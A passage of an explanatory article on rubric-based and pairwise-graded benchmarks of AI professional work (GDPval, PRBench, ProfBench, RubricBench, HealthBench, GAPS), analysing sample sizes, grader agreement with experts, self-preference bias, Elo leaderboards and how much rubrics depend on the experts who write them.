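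Transformer gives the example of a recreation worker. A camp director might think managing activities and renting out equipment is most of the job, while someone at a city community centre might spend far more time scheduling rooms and doing paperwork. Five tasks could easily miss one of these versions of the job.

Five tasks are also too few for a reliable score. Suppose that a model's true win rate in an occupation is 50%, leaving ties aside, and that the tasks are independent of each other. The standard error is the typical gap between the measured win rate and the true one that comes from the luck of which tasks are in the test:

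standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true win rate and n is the number of tasks. For the five tasks in one occupation, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win at most one of the five about 19% of the time, and at least four just as often. For all 220 tasks the standard error is 3.4 points, which is small enough to be useful.

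A sector has about 25 gold tasks, so its measured win rate has a standard error of about 10 points, and the true rate could easily be 15 or 20 points higher or lower. That uncertainty applies to Transformer's summary of the results, which was that Claude is about as good as a human at government work.

This calculation treats each task as a single win or loss. OpenAI made nine comparisons per task, so a model can win some and lose others on the same task. This reduces the error but can't remove it. If win rates on individual tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, five tasks would still leave a standard error of 13 points, however many graders judged them. The error would be larger if one expert wrote several of the five, since those tasks would probably resemble each other.

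OpenAI could get more precise results by spreading its graders over more tasks. One comparison for each of the 1,320 tasks would cost about $114,000 at the same rates, a third less than nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks. The standard error would be 1.4 points overall and 9 points for a single occupation. Reducing the error to 5 points for every occupation would take 100 tasks in each, or 4,400 in total. At the current average, those deliverables would be worth $1.7 million. Repeated grading is still useful for showing how often experts disagree.

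Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks from GDPval that need extensive tacit knowledge (what people know from experience and rarely write down), proprietary software, personally identifiable information or contact with other people, so adding more tasks under the same rules wouldn't cover this work. For example, the lawyer in the bakery example might call the landlord's agent to ask whether the tenant could negotiate a way out of the lease. A GDPval task couldn't include that call, even though it could matter more to the baker than anything in a written summary.

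Newer tests are meant to be more realistic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions an internal GDPval v2, with long workflows from real projects in sectors like consulting, finance and design. More realistic tasks take longer to write, run and grade, so the same budget pays for fewer of them. GDPx covers eleven fields and excludes government, real estate and insurance because, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis expects early AI revenue to come from other fields. Like OpenAI's use of total wages to pick occupations, this is sensible for studying the economic effects of AI, but it leaves out a lot of work that people do for little or no pay.

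### Coverage in PRBench and ProfBench

PRBench and ProfBench have far fewer fields than GDPval. PRBench makes up for this with more tasks in each.

| Test | Tasks | Fields | Average tasks per field | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, gold subset | 220 | 44 occupations | 5 | Files such as documents, spreadsheets and slides |
| GDPval, full set | 1,320 | 44 occupations | 30 | The same |
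| PRBench | 1,100 | 25 topics in finance and law | 44 | A reply in a chat |
| ProfBench | 80 | Physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | 20 | A text report of several pages |

Akyürek and colleagues count 114 countries and dependencies in PRBench, and 47 states and territories within the US, based on an automatic classification of the questions. If the 1,100 tasks were spread evenly over those 114 places, each would have fewer than ten, and the users' messages are all in English. The overall score is good evidence about legal and financial questions in general, but poor evidence about the law of any one small country.

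PRBench also covers only part of what lawyers and financial analysts do. Akyürek and colleagues designed its questions to be answered by reasoning, without tools. A model doesn't have to build a spreadsheet or search for case law, though both are a large part of these jobs. GDPval's tasks are better in this respect, because the model has to produce the actual file.

ProfBench has the fewest tasks, and NVIDIA keeps half of them private to guard against models training on them. The published scores therefore come from 40 tasks, or about ten per field. GPT-5 scored 49.3% in physics and 80.0% in consulting. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the physics score, but this only measures variation between 16 attempts at the same tasks. A different set of physics tasks could have changed the score by much more.

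The ProfBench writers also wanted requests that would be difficult for the best models of July 2025, and they couldn't use internal company documents. The set's questions are therefore harder than those a consultant gets in an average week, but they include none of the confidential client files a consultant works from.

### Can a model write the rubric instead?

Expert time is the main cost of a rubric benchmark, so the obvious saving is to have a language model write the rubrics. *RubricBench* provides a direct test of this. It has 1,147 pairs of answers with a human verdict on which answer in each pair is better, and an automated grader has to pick the same one. The grader works with no rubric, with a rubric that it has written itself, or with a rubric from human experts who hadn't seen the answers. Seven models took the test, with these percentages of correct choices:

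| Automated grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The averages are 50%, 56% and 83%, and guessing would give 50%. These models could apply a good rubric fairly well, but they couldn't write one. Extra computing power didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it produced 32 rubrics per task instead of 4. With only two human criteria, picked at random, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself.

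The main problem seems to be that models miss important criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. *RubricBench* calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be reasonable even if the human expert didn't think of it.

One request in the set reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric doesn't address the missing rate and gives credit for correct arithmetic with an invented one, such as 3%. Still, the human rubric isn't obviously right, because some users would be happy with a worked example at a stated rate.

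The gap of 22 to 28 points between human and generated rubrics is probably larger than it would be on ordinary answers, because *RubricBench* deliberately uses difficult pairs of answers, including many where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. This is also why some models did worse than guessing when they had no rubric. Most of the requests are about general chat, coding and science, and few involve anything like a lease or an investment memo.

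Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tested generated rubrics on tasks closer to professional work. They used ProfBench, PRBench, HealthBench and ACE, a set of consumer tasks such as shopping and home repairs. Their method has three stages:

- GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics. The method keeps the one that best separates sample answers by a strong model from those by a weak one.
- Further model calls look for missing criteria, partly by writing deliberately bad answers and checking whether the rubric penalises their faults.
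- The method deletes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, and criteria that an evasive answer would satisfy.

One HealthBench task is a message about a friend with a swollen throat after eating peanuts. The draft rubric had a criterion that the answer should not reassure the user that they can manage the situation at home. This criterion was removed in the last stage because an answer with almost no advice would also meet it.

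Eight models then answered each task, and Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the eight answers twice, by the generated rubric and by the expert's. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which is 1 when the orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between an answer's two ranks, and n is the number of answers. The average correlation was 0.516 on PRBench, 0.424 on ProfBench, 0.388 on HealthBench, 0.385 on ACE, and 0.428 across all four. Drafts without selection or editing averaged 0.359.

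These correlations are weak if the aim is to replace an expert. If the generated rubric ranks the expert's favourite answer seventh out of eight and leaves the other seven in the right order, ρ is 0.5. If it ranks the favourite last, ρ is 0.33. An average of 0.43 is therefore about what would result if the generated rubric put the expert's favourite at or near the bottom of every list and kept the other answers in order.

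Two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical orders either, so 1 is an unfair standard. Errors on single tasks may also cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks, so the overall ranking of models could be much more accurate than these figures suggest. Averaging wouldn't help if the generated rubrics consistently favoured one kind of answer, such as long ones.

The generated rubrics still relied partly on expert work. The method was given an expert's step-by-step reasoning on each task for PRBench, and an example answer written by a person for HealthBench. Someone starting with only a list of requests might get worse results. The generated rubrics were also about twice as long as the experts' on average, which makes each answer more expensive to grade.

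Better methods haven't closed the gap that *RubricBench* found. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried their rubrics on its pairs, and their scores agreed with the human verdict 59.8% of the time, even after they left out every pair with close scores. Stronger models may do better, since GPT-5.1 is now several generations old. But newer models in *RubricBench* were only slightly better than older ones at writing rubrics, so there is little reason yet to assume that newer models alone will close the gap.

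Generated rubrics look more useful for training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on HealthBench requests, using their generated rubrics to reward good answers. Its score on other HealthBench requests, graded with the physicians' rubrics, was 20.5% higher than before training. This is evidence that training with generated rubrics can teach a model some of what physicians want, but it doesn't show how much more the model would have learned from the physicians' own rubrics.

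For benchmarks, the evidence supports having a model draft the rubric but not having it replace the expert. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and improve every generated rubric, which they say still saves an enormous amount of time over starting from scratch. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Editing is also least likely to fix missing criteria, the main weakness that *RubricBench* found.

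It may work better for the expert to write the few most important criteria before seeing a draft. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria chosen by people, recovered the most human criteria of the five rubric-generation methods in *RubricBench*. In the bakery example, the lawyer would write the criterion about the roof and the model would draft the rest.

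## How are answers graded, and do automated graders agree with experts?

Benchmark developers test an automated grader by having experts grade some of the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. The type of verdict depends on the grading procedure, and there are two main procedures.

### Two ways to grade

GDPval uses pairwise comparison. An expert ranks the unlabelled deliverables, then writes a detailed justification, and each ranking becomes a win, a tie or a loss for the model against the human professional. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, lists two scores from the public leaderboard, one for wins alone and one for wins plus ties. The two scores are easy to confuse. The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 includes ties, while the 39.0% that Patwardhan and colleagues use for GPT-5 in their cost estimates counts only wins.

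HealthBench and PRBench grade one criterion at a time. A program sends the automated grader the conversation, the model's answer and a single criterion, and the grader reports whether the answer meets it. The program repeats this for the whole rubric and adds up the weights of the criteria met, so the grader never has to rate the answer overall. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of Google's AI search summaries, needed 41,180 separate requests to GPT-4.1.

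One of GDPval's public tasks, shown on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, illustrates how much the procedure matters. A sound technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan for the venues. The plan needs icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitors (the speakers that let musicians hear themselves), plus numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The drummer's monitor must be at about the 10 o'clock position.

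A grader with a criterion about the drummer's monitor would know exactly where to look. Without one, an expert comparing two plans might miss a monitor on the wrong side, especially on a crowded page. But the expert would immediately notice overlapping icons or labels too small to read in a dark venue, which a rubric covers only if its writer thought of them.

More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares, a fault few rubric writers would have predicted. It lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a general prompt that told it to convert its files to images and check them. The black squares disappeared, and human graders preferred its work about 5 percentage points more often.

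A pairwise verdict doesn't show how much worse the losing answer was. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts all these losses equally, whereas a rubric can take off 10 points for the dangerous ones.

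It's also hard to tell why graders preferred one answer to another. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, so Claude's higher overall score doesn't show which model's content was better.

Some newer benchmarks combine the procedures. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test built around long business projects. Graders use pass/fail criteria to check whether the model completed the task, and pairwise comparisons to judge the depth of its analysis and the quality of its presentation. Harvey added a check for fabrications to its legal tasks after finding, in human comparisons, that fabrications were a main factor in which of two otherwise comprehensive answers its experts preferred. A rubric can't list every false statement a model might invent, so one model now looks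 for claims that the case documents contradict or don't support, and a second model reviews each flagged claim.

### How blind is a blind comparison?

OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content of the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models anyway. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

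The headline score could be biased if experts can tell the model's work from the human's, which is probably easier than recognising a particular model. An expert who distrusts AI might judge the model's work more harshly, and one who is impressed by AI might judge it more favourably. Nobody can tell from the win rates which effect is larger, or whether either matters much. Asking graders to guess the source of each deliverable would at least show how often the blinding fails.

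### GDPval's agreement figures

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders on one deliverable is then:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Patwardhan and colleagues give two graders an agreement score of 1 if they choose the same deliverable, 0 if they choose opposite ones, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. They average this score over all pairs of experts who graded the same deliverable, and then over deliverables. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and their automated grader, which is based on GPT-5 and makes the same pairwise comparisons.

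These figures look less impressive when compared with chance. Two graders who each pick a winner at random agree 50% of the time. If they each pick at random between win, tie and loss, there are nine equally likely combinations. Three are identical and score 1, four include exactly one tie and score 0.5, and two are opposite and score 0. The average is (3 + 2) / 9, or about 56%.

If guessing produces 50% agreement, the experts get 42% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the automated grader gets 31%. If guessing produces 56% agreement, the figures are 34% and 23%. The automated grader is only 5 points behind the experts, as OpenAI says, but those 5 points are between a quarter and a third of the experts' margin over chance.

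The half marks for ties also reward a grader for not picking a winner. A grader that always answered "tie" would score 66.7%, slightly more than OpenAI's grader, if the experts called a tie in a third of comparisons, and 55% if they did so in a tenth.

What does 71% say about how often an expert is right? Suppose that every pair has a correct verdict, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently finds the correct verdict with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

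agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two experts agree 70.8% of the time, then each expert's accuracy, a, is about 82%. An automated grader with accuracy g agrees with an expert at a rate of a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g), so an agreement rate of 65.7% means that g is about 74%. On these assumptions, an expert picks the wrong deliverable about once in every five or six comparisons, and the automated grader about once in four.

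Errors like these pull a win rate towards 50%, because a model whose answers are usually worse gets more undeserved wins than undeserved losses. If experts are right 82% of the time, a model that should win 30% of its comparisons will appear to win 37%. Noisy grading could therefore explain some of the apparent closeness between models and professionals.

The calculation is too simple because it gives every pair the same error rate. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, excluding ties. That is hard to reconcile with experts making mistakes on 18% of all pairs, since mistakes alone would have given GPT-4o more wins. Experts must be more reliable when one deliverable is clearly worse, and less reliable when the two are close.

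Patwardhan and colleagues find that agreement is highest for the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Part of this comes from how agreement is measured. GPT-4o wins about one time in eight, and two graders who picked winners at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins 39% of the time, random picks at the matching rate would agree only 52% of the time. Agreement therefore tends to fall as models approach human quality, even if the graders are just as careful.

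The second look at GPT-5's losses gives a rough check on the experts' figure. In 23% of those ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's deliverable was better. The rating options revealed that the first expert had preferred the human's work, which may have discouraged some disagreement.

The 65.7% figure excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably. It has no internet access, so it can't handle a task that involves finding music online. It runs only Python, which rules out three software tasks in other languages. It also has trouble with sounds other than speech, and it lacks some fonts, so documents can render differently than they would on a normal computer.

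### PRBench and HealthBench

Criterion-by-criterion grading needs a measure other than percent agreement, because one verdict can be much more common than the other. Suppose a physician checks an answer against 100 criteria and marks 80 as met. A grader that marks every criterion as met agrees with the physician 80% of the time without reading the answer.

Macro-F1 deals with this by scoring the two verdicts separately. For the verdict "met", the formula is:

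F1 = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + grader only + physician only)

Here "both" is the number of criteria that the grader and the physician both marked as met, and the other two terms count the criteria that only one of them marked as met. The same formula gives a second F1 for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The careless grader gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

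Now take a grader that has read the answer:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 70 | 10 |
| Physician: not met | 9 | 11 |

In this example, the grader's F1 is 140/159, or 0.88, for "met" and 22/41, or 0.54, for "not met". These average to a macro-F1 of 0.71, although the grader and the physician gave the same verdict on 81 of the 100 criteria. Macro-F1 is therefore not the same measure as GDPval's 71%. The grader also marked as "met" almost half of the criteria that the answer had failed.

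Akyürek and colleagues tested PRBench's graders on 101 tasks. Two experts and three models checked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against every criterion. At PRBench's average rubric length, that is about 3,500 verdicts per grader. Besides macro-F1, they report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' figures are averages over the two experts:

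| Grader | Macro-F1 with an expert | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |

The two better models agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Their agreement was slightly lower than the second expert's on one measure and slightly higher on the other, so the differences are probably noise. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the grader because it was cheaper to run.

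A kappa of 0.589 means that agreement covered about 59% of the distance from chance to perfect, compared with 42% for GDPval's experts. The comparison is rough because the subjects and measures differ, but the higher agreement makes sense. It's easier to agree on whether an answer mentions a certain tax rule than on which of two business plans is better.

For HealthBench, OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1's grades and physicians'. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check in 2026 because its coders lacked the clinical training to check the medical verdicts themselves. GPT-4.1 again graded a random sample of 3,000 graded examples from OpenAI's published data, with 6,200 physician verdicts, and the macro-F1 was 0.707. Physicians' agreement with one another was lower, at 0.681.

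The new result shows that GPT-4.1 still grades as it did in 2025, which matters because Artificial Analysis also still uses it to grade HealthBench. The result is weaker evidence about the search summaries, because the physicians judged older answers from other models and used only the consensus criteria, which made up about 15% of the criteria GPT-4.1 applied to the summaries.

The summaries met 91% of the consensus criteria on accuracy and completeness, but only 43% of the conversation-specific ones. The conversation-specific criteria may well be easier to grade because they name particular facts, but the physicians' data can't confirm this.

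### Do graders favour their own model family?

A language model used as a grader may favour text that resembles its own. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed less with experts when it graded work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. When it graded work by other companies' models, its agreement with experts was closer to the level of agreement among experts.

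The low agreement is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it, because the grader could just as easily have been too harsh on OpenAI's models as too generous. Comparing win rates is a better test. If the automated grader gives OpenAI's models more wins than the experts do, but doesn't do the same for other strong models, it is favouring OpenAI's.

A common precaution is to use graders from several companies. For the Harvey tasks, Artificial Analysis has models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic grade every criterion, and averages their verdicts. It checked whether each grader favoured models from its own family and found minimal bias. That finding may not apply to pairwise comparison, which is more subjective than deciding whether a document meets a specific legal criterion.

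### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval, without human graders. It compares different models' deliverables in pairs on the 220 public tasks. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged every pair in the first version.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work, criticized the GDPval-AA benchmark in April 2026. He argued that having Gemini judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing" and that people should stop reporting the benchmark, according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026).

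In June, Artificial Analysis released a second version. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the main changes included replacing the single judge with a panel of three and introducing a new scale on which human professionals' work scores about 1000 points. Mollick objected again, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), because the benchmark relies on AI judges and the basis of the human score is unclear.

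In the current version, 2.1, a model gets up to 250 turns to complete a task, with tools for running code and browsing the web. A program then picks two models' deliverables for the same task and randomly labels them A and B. One judge, drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, receives the request, the reference files and both deliverables, with documents supplied as text and as images. Gemini judges every task with audio or video. The judge chooses the deliverable that responds better to the request, and a tie counts as half a win for each side.

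Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

On a leaderboard that includes models from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These three are effectively tied, because a model with a 9-point lead is expected to win only 51% of the time and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points either way. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rating of 1733, and Opus 5.5 is expected to beat it 68% of the time.

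When the second version came out in June, Claude Fable 5 had 1818 points and human work was set at 1000. The same formula implies that the judges would prefer Fable 5's deliverable to an experienced professional's about 99% of the time. That may be right, since models have improved a great deal since OpenAI's first human-graded results, but human graders would have to confirm it. Version 2.1 no longer ties the scale to human work and instead sets one DeepSeek model at 1600. This avoids implying an unconfirmed win rate against professionals, but a rating no longer shows directly how a model compares with a person.

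Using three judges weakens any self-preference without removing it. If each judge favoured its own family, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would benefit in about a third of their comparisons, while Meta's and Kimi's would never benefit. The leaderboard suggests that the effect can't be very large, since Meta and Kimi are in second and third place and no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen, even though one judge is OpenAI's.

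Mollick's broader objection, that the judges are AI models, still stands. OpenAI's 66% figure suggests that a model's verdicts on these tasks are informative but clearly worse than an expert's. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer judges may do better. Mollick's point about public questions applies to every version, since all use the same 220 tasks. To prevent gaming, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave tests with private tasks more weight in its overall index in September. GDPval-AA, which was the largest part of that index in June at 20%, is now reported separately.

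### Agreement is not accuracy

An automated grader that matches the experts' level of agreement can still be wrong, and so can the experts. Physicians disagree for many reasons, and only some of those are mistakes. Suppose three physicians check a criterion, and two mark it as met but the third doesn't. Only one of the three pairs of physicians agrees, while a grader that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three physicians. The grader therefore gets a higher agreement score than the physicians do, even if the third physician is the only one who noticed a dangerous dose. GPT-4.1's higher score (0.707, against 0.681 for the physicians) could come from this effect, from better grading, or from both.

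Average agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If a grader is right 74% of the time and its errors fall equally on both sides, a model that deserves to win half of its comparisons will still have a 50% win rate. If every error favours the model, for example because the grader scores long reports higher, the win rate will be 76%. Agreement with experts could be the same in both cases. A single automated grader repeats its bias in every comparison. When many experts grade, their individual mistakes tend to even out, although experts can share a bias too.

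In the study of Google's summaries, one consensus criterion requires an answer to be free of factual errors, and GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the summaries to which that criterion applied. For 2,065 questions, the rubric also included a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to check for. GPT-4.1 found such claims in 22.2% of those summaries, and in 28% of the ones that had passed the general check. Some of the claims may be risky without being false, so not all of these verdicts contradict each other. But GPT-4.1 evidently overlooked many problems until a criterion specified what to look for. A busy physician could easily overlook them too, so the two could agree on an unreliable verdict.

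Experiments with known errors avoid this difficulty. Farrow and colleagues knew which of their medical answers contained a falsehood, so they could count correct verdicts directly. But such a test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

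## How much does a rubric depend on the expert who wrote it?

Experts can require different things of an answer, give the same requirement different weights, or disagree about whether a particular answer meets it. In the bakery example, the second lawyer dropped one requirement and reduced one penalty, which raised the answer's score from 0.40 to 0.83. Dropping the requirement alone would have raised it to 0.50, and reducing the penalty alone to 0.67. A grader who decided that calling a lease standard isn't the same as calling it safe would have raised it to 0.80 without any change to the rubric.

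The expert who writes a rubric decides the requirements and their weights, and the grader decides whether an answer meets each requirement. Most published data are about graders, because they are easier to study. Researchers only have to show two people the same answer and criterion.

### How often physicians disagree about an answer

HealthBench has the largest set of such data, with 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on its 34 consensus criteria. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one answer. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

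Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance of the verdicts, a measure of how much they differ from each other, into three parts:

- **The physician (2.4%).** Some physicians are stricter than others. The typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is about 7 percentage points away from the average.
- **The criterion (15.8%).** Some criteria are harder to meet than others. The typical criterion's rate is about 17 points away from the average.
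- **The residual (81.8%).** This is everything that a physician's general strictness and a criterion's general difficulty don't explain.

The residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in the physicians' judgment, also includes real differences between answers. If one answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the physicians may all give the first a "met" and the second a "not met", so the verdicts vary even though the physicians agree.

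A rough calculation can separate the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians give different verdicts:

variance within a case ≈ 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11

About 60% of the total variance of 0.18 is disagreement between physicians, and the other 40% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree on. Differences in how strict the physicians are have a variance of 0.0043, or about 4% of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tested this directly by leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians, and the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

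Physicians with similar overall standards disagree about particular answers, so replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would reduce disagreement very little. It's also hard to predict which answers they will disagree about. Which criterion they are grading explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagree. Medical specialty doesn't help much either, since no two of the 26 specialties had clearly different rates of disagreement.

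Missing information was one of the few things that did make a difference. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplies the odds of disagreement by 2.55, from 0.132/0.868 when there is no uncertainty to 0.28/0.72. These odds are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. Real medical uncertainty has no detectable effect on the odds, with a ratio of 1.01.

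Surprisingly, doctors don't disagree most where the medicine is unsettled. This may be because they know when the evidence is unsettled and agree that a good answer should admit it. But if a user doesn't mention their age or medication, each doctor has to guess, and they may guess differently.

The result doesn't prove that adding the missing details would bring physicians into agreement. Conversations with missing information may need different criteria, such as whether the answer asks for that information, and these may be harder to judge. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30%. The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even with the details added.

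Another limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The same overall disagreement rate can also have very different causes. It would be about 22.5% if 13% of physicians dissented on every case, or if physicians were evenly split on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. In the first situation, a benchmark could safely use the majority verdict, but in the second, nearly half of its verdicts would be arbitrary.

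No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

The study also varies only the graders, so it can't show how much HealthBench would differ if someone else had written it.

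### Do the weights match what matters?

There is much less evidence about weights, although some benchmarks give experts a lot of freedom in setting them. *Xpertbench*, for example, has no rule about how often its experts can use each number on its scale.

Doubling every weight in a rubric doesn't change any scores, because the formula divides by the total, so only the ratios between weights matter. Suppose a rubric has one central requirement and five minor ones. If the expert gives the central one 10 points and the others 1 point each, the central one is worth 67% of the score. If the expert instead gives the minor ones 7 points each, the central one is worth 22%. Two experts could agree on which requirement is the most important and still produce these two rubrics.

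Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested whether experts' weights match the importance of the criteria. They took 30 rubrics from GDPval and 30 from Terminal-Bench, which tests models on technical tasks at a computer's command line. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task, and Aich and colleagues turned the votes into a content validity ratio, a measure from educational testing:

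ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ (half the panel)

With a panel of five, the ratio is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, 0.2 if three do, and −1 if nobody does. Aich and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between these ratios and the experts' weights, ignoring the weights' signs. In 12 rubrics, the panel rated every criterion the same, so no correlation could be calculated. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, which means the experts tended to give larger weights to criteria that the panel considered less essential. The average correlation was weak, at 0.195.

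However, this "expert panel" consisted of GPT-5.5 rather than people. For each task, the model read the instructions, invented five one-line profiles of experts, and judged the criteria in those roles. For a task about emergency cardiac care, the profiles included an ambulance service's medical director, a cardiologist and an auditor of clinical records. Five roles played by one model are likely to overlook the same important points, as the models in *RubricBench* did. When the panel and the task's author disagree, the author may well be right, especially if they have done the job for a real client.

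Chance could also explain the ten negative correlations. Aich and colleagues' test statistics imply that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30. A bell curve with that spread and an average of 0.195 would put about 12 of the 48 correlations below zero. The rubrics seem to have about 14 criteria each, few enough for chance alone to produce a standard deviation of about 0.28. The experts who wrote those ten rubrics might therefore be no worse at weighting than the other 38. The weak average correlation is more convincing evidence that experts' weights differ from the model's assessments of importance.

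Aich and colleagues also calculated the highest score an answer could get on each rubric if it failed one criterion that the panel called essential but met all the others. The average across rubrics was 95%. Equal weighting is enough to produce this result. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, failing any one of them lowers the score by 5%, even if that failure makes the answer useless to the client.

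### Can guidelines replace the expert's judgment?

*GAPS* objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no reasons for their criteria and weights. As a result, two similar questions can have different standards, and readers can't tell whether the medical evidence supports a "correct" answer.

*GAPS* derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, and the test version uses an American guideline on non-small cell lung cancer. A program collects the works the guideline cites, then the works those cite, and so on for three steps. For each question, a language model searches this collection, starting with the guideline and moving on to systematic reviews, trials and weaker evidence. The model then writes an answer and extracts criteria from it, with their sources.

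Each positive criterion goes into one of three tiers. Must-have criteria cover the decisive content, such as the right treatment or dose. Should-have criteria cover important conditions, and nice-to-have criteria cover extras such as optional monitoring. All criteria in a tier have the same weight. An answer loses points for unsafe statements according to how much harm they could do, and a single critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduces the score to zero.

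A reader who doubts a criterion can look up its source in the guideline, and an answer can't make up for a dangerous recommendation with many minor correct points. But the guideline doesn't supply the weights. Someone has to choose a weight for each tier, and a language model assigns each criterion to a tier.

The evidence for the method is also limited. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, all from one guideline on one disease. The automated grades agreed with those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, but this tests whether the grader applies the criteria correctly, not whether the criteria drawn from the guideline are the right ones or in the right tiers. *GAPS* concludes that people still need to check the rubrics.

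Guidelines are also least useful for the questions that most need an expert's judgment. Only 7 of the 92 questions are about situations that the evidence doesn't fully cover, such as how to manage a set of small lung nodules in the second trimester of pregnancy, for which there is no direct recommendation. For these questions, the program has to broaden its search to other patients or similar treatments, and the resulting criteria are less certain. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual questions and 0.45 on these. The score may be lower because the model reasons less well under uncertainty, but it could also be lower because the rubrics are worse.

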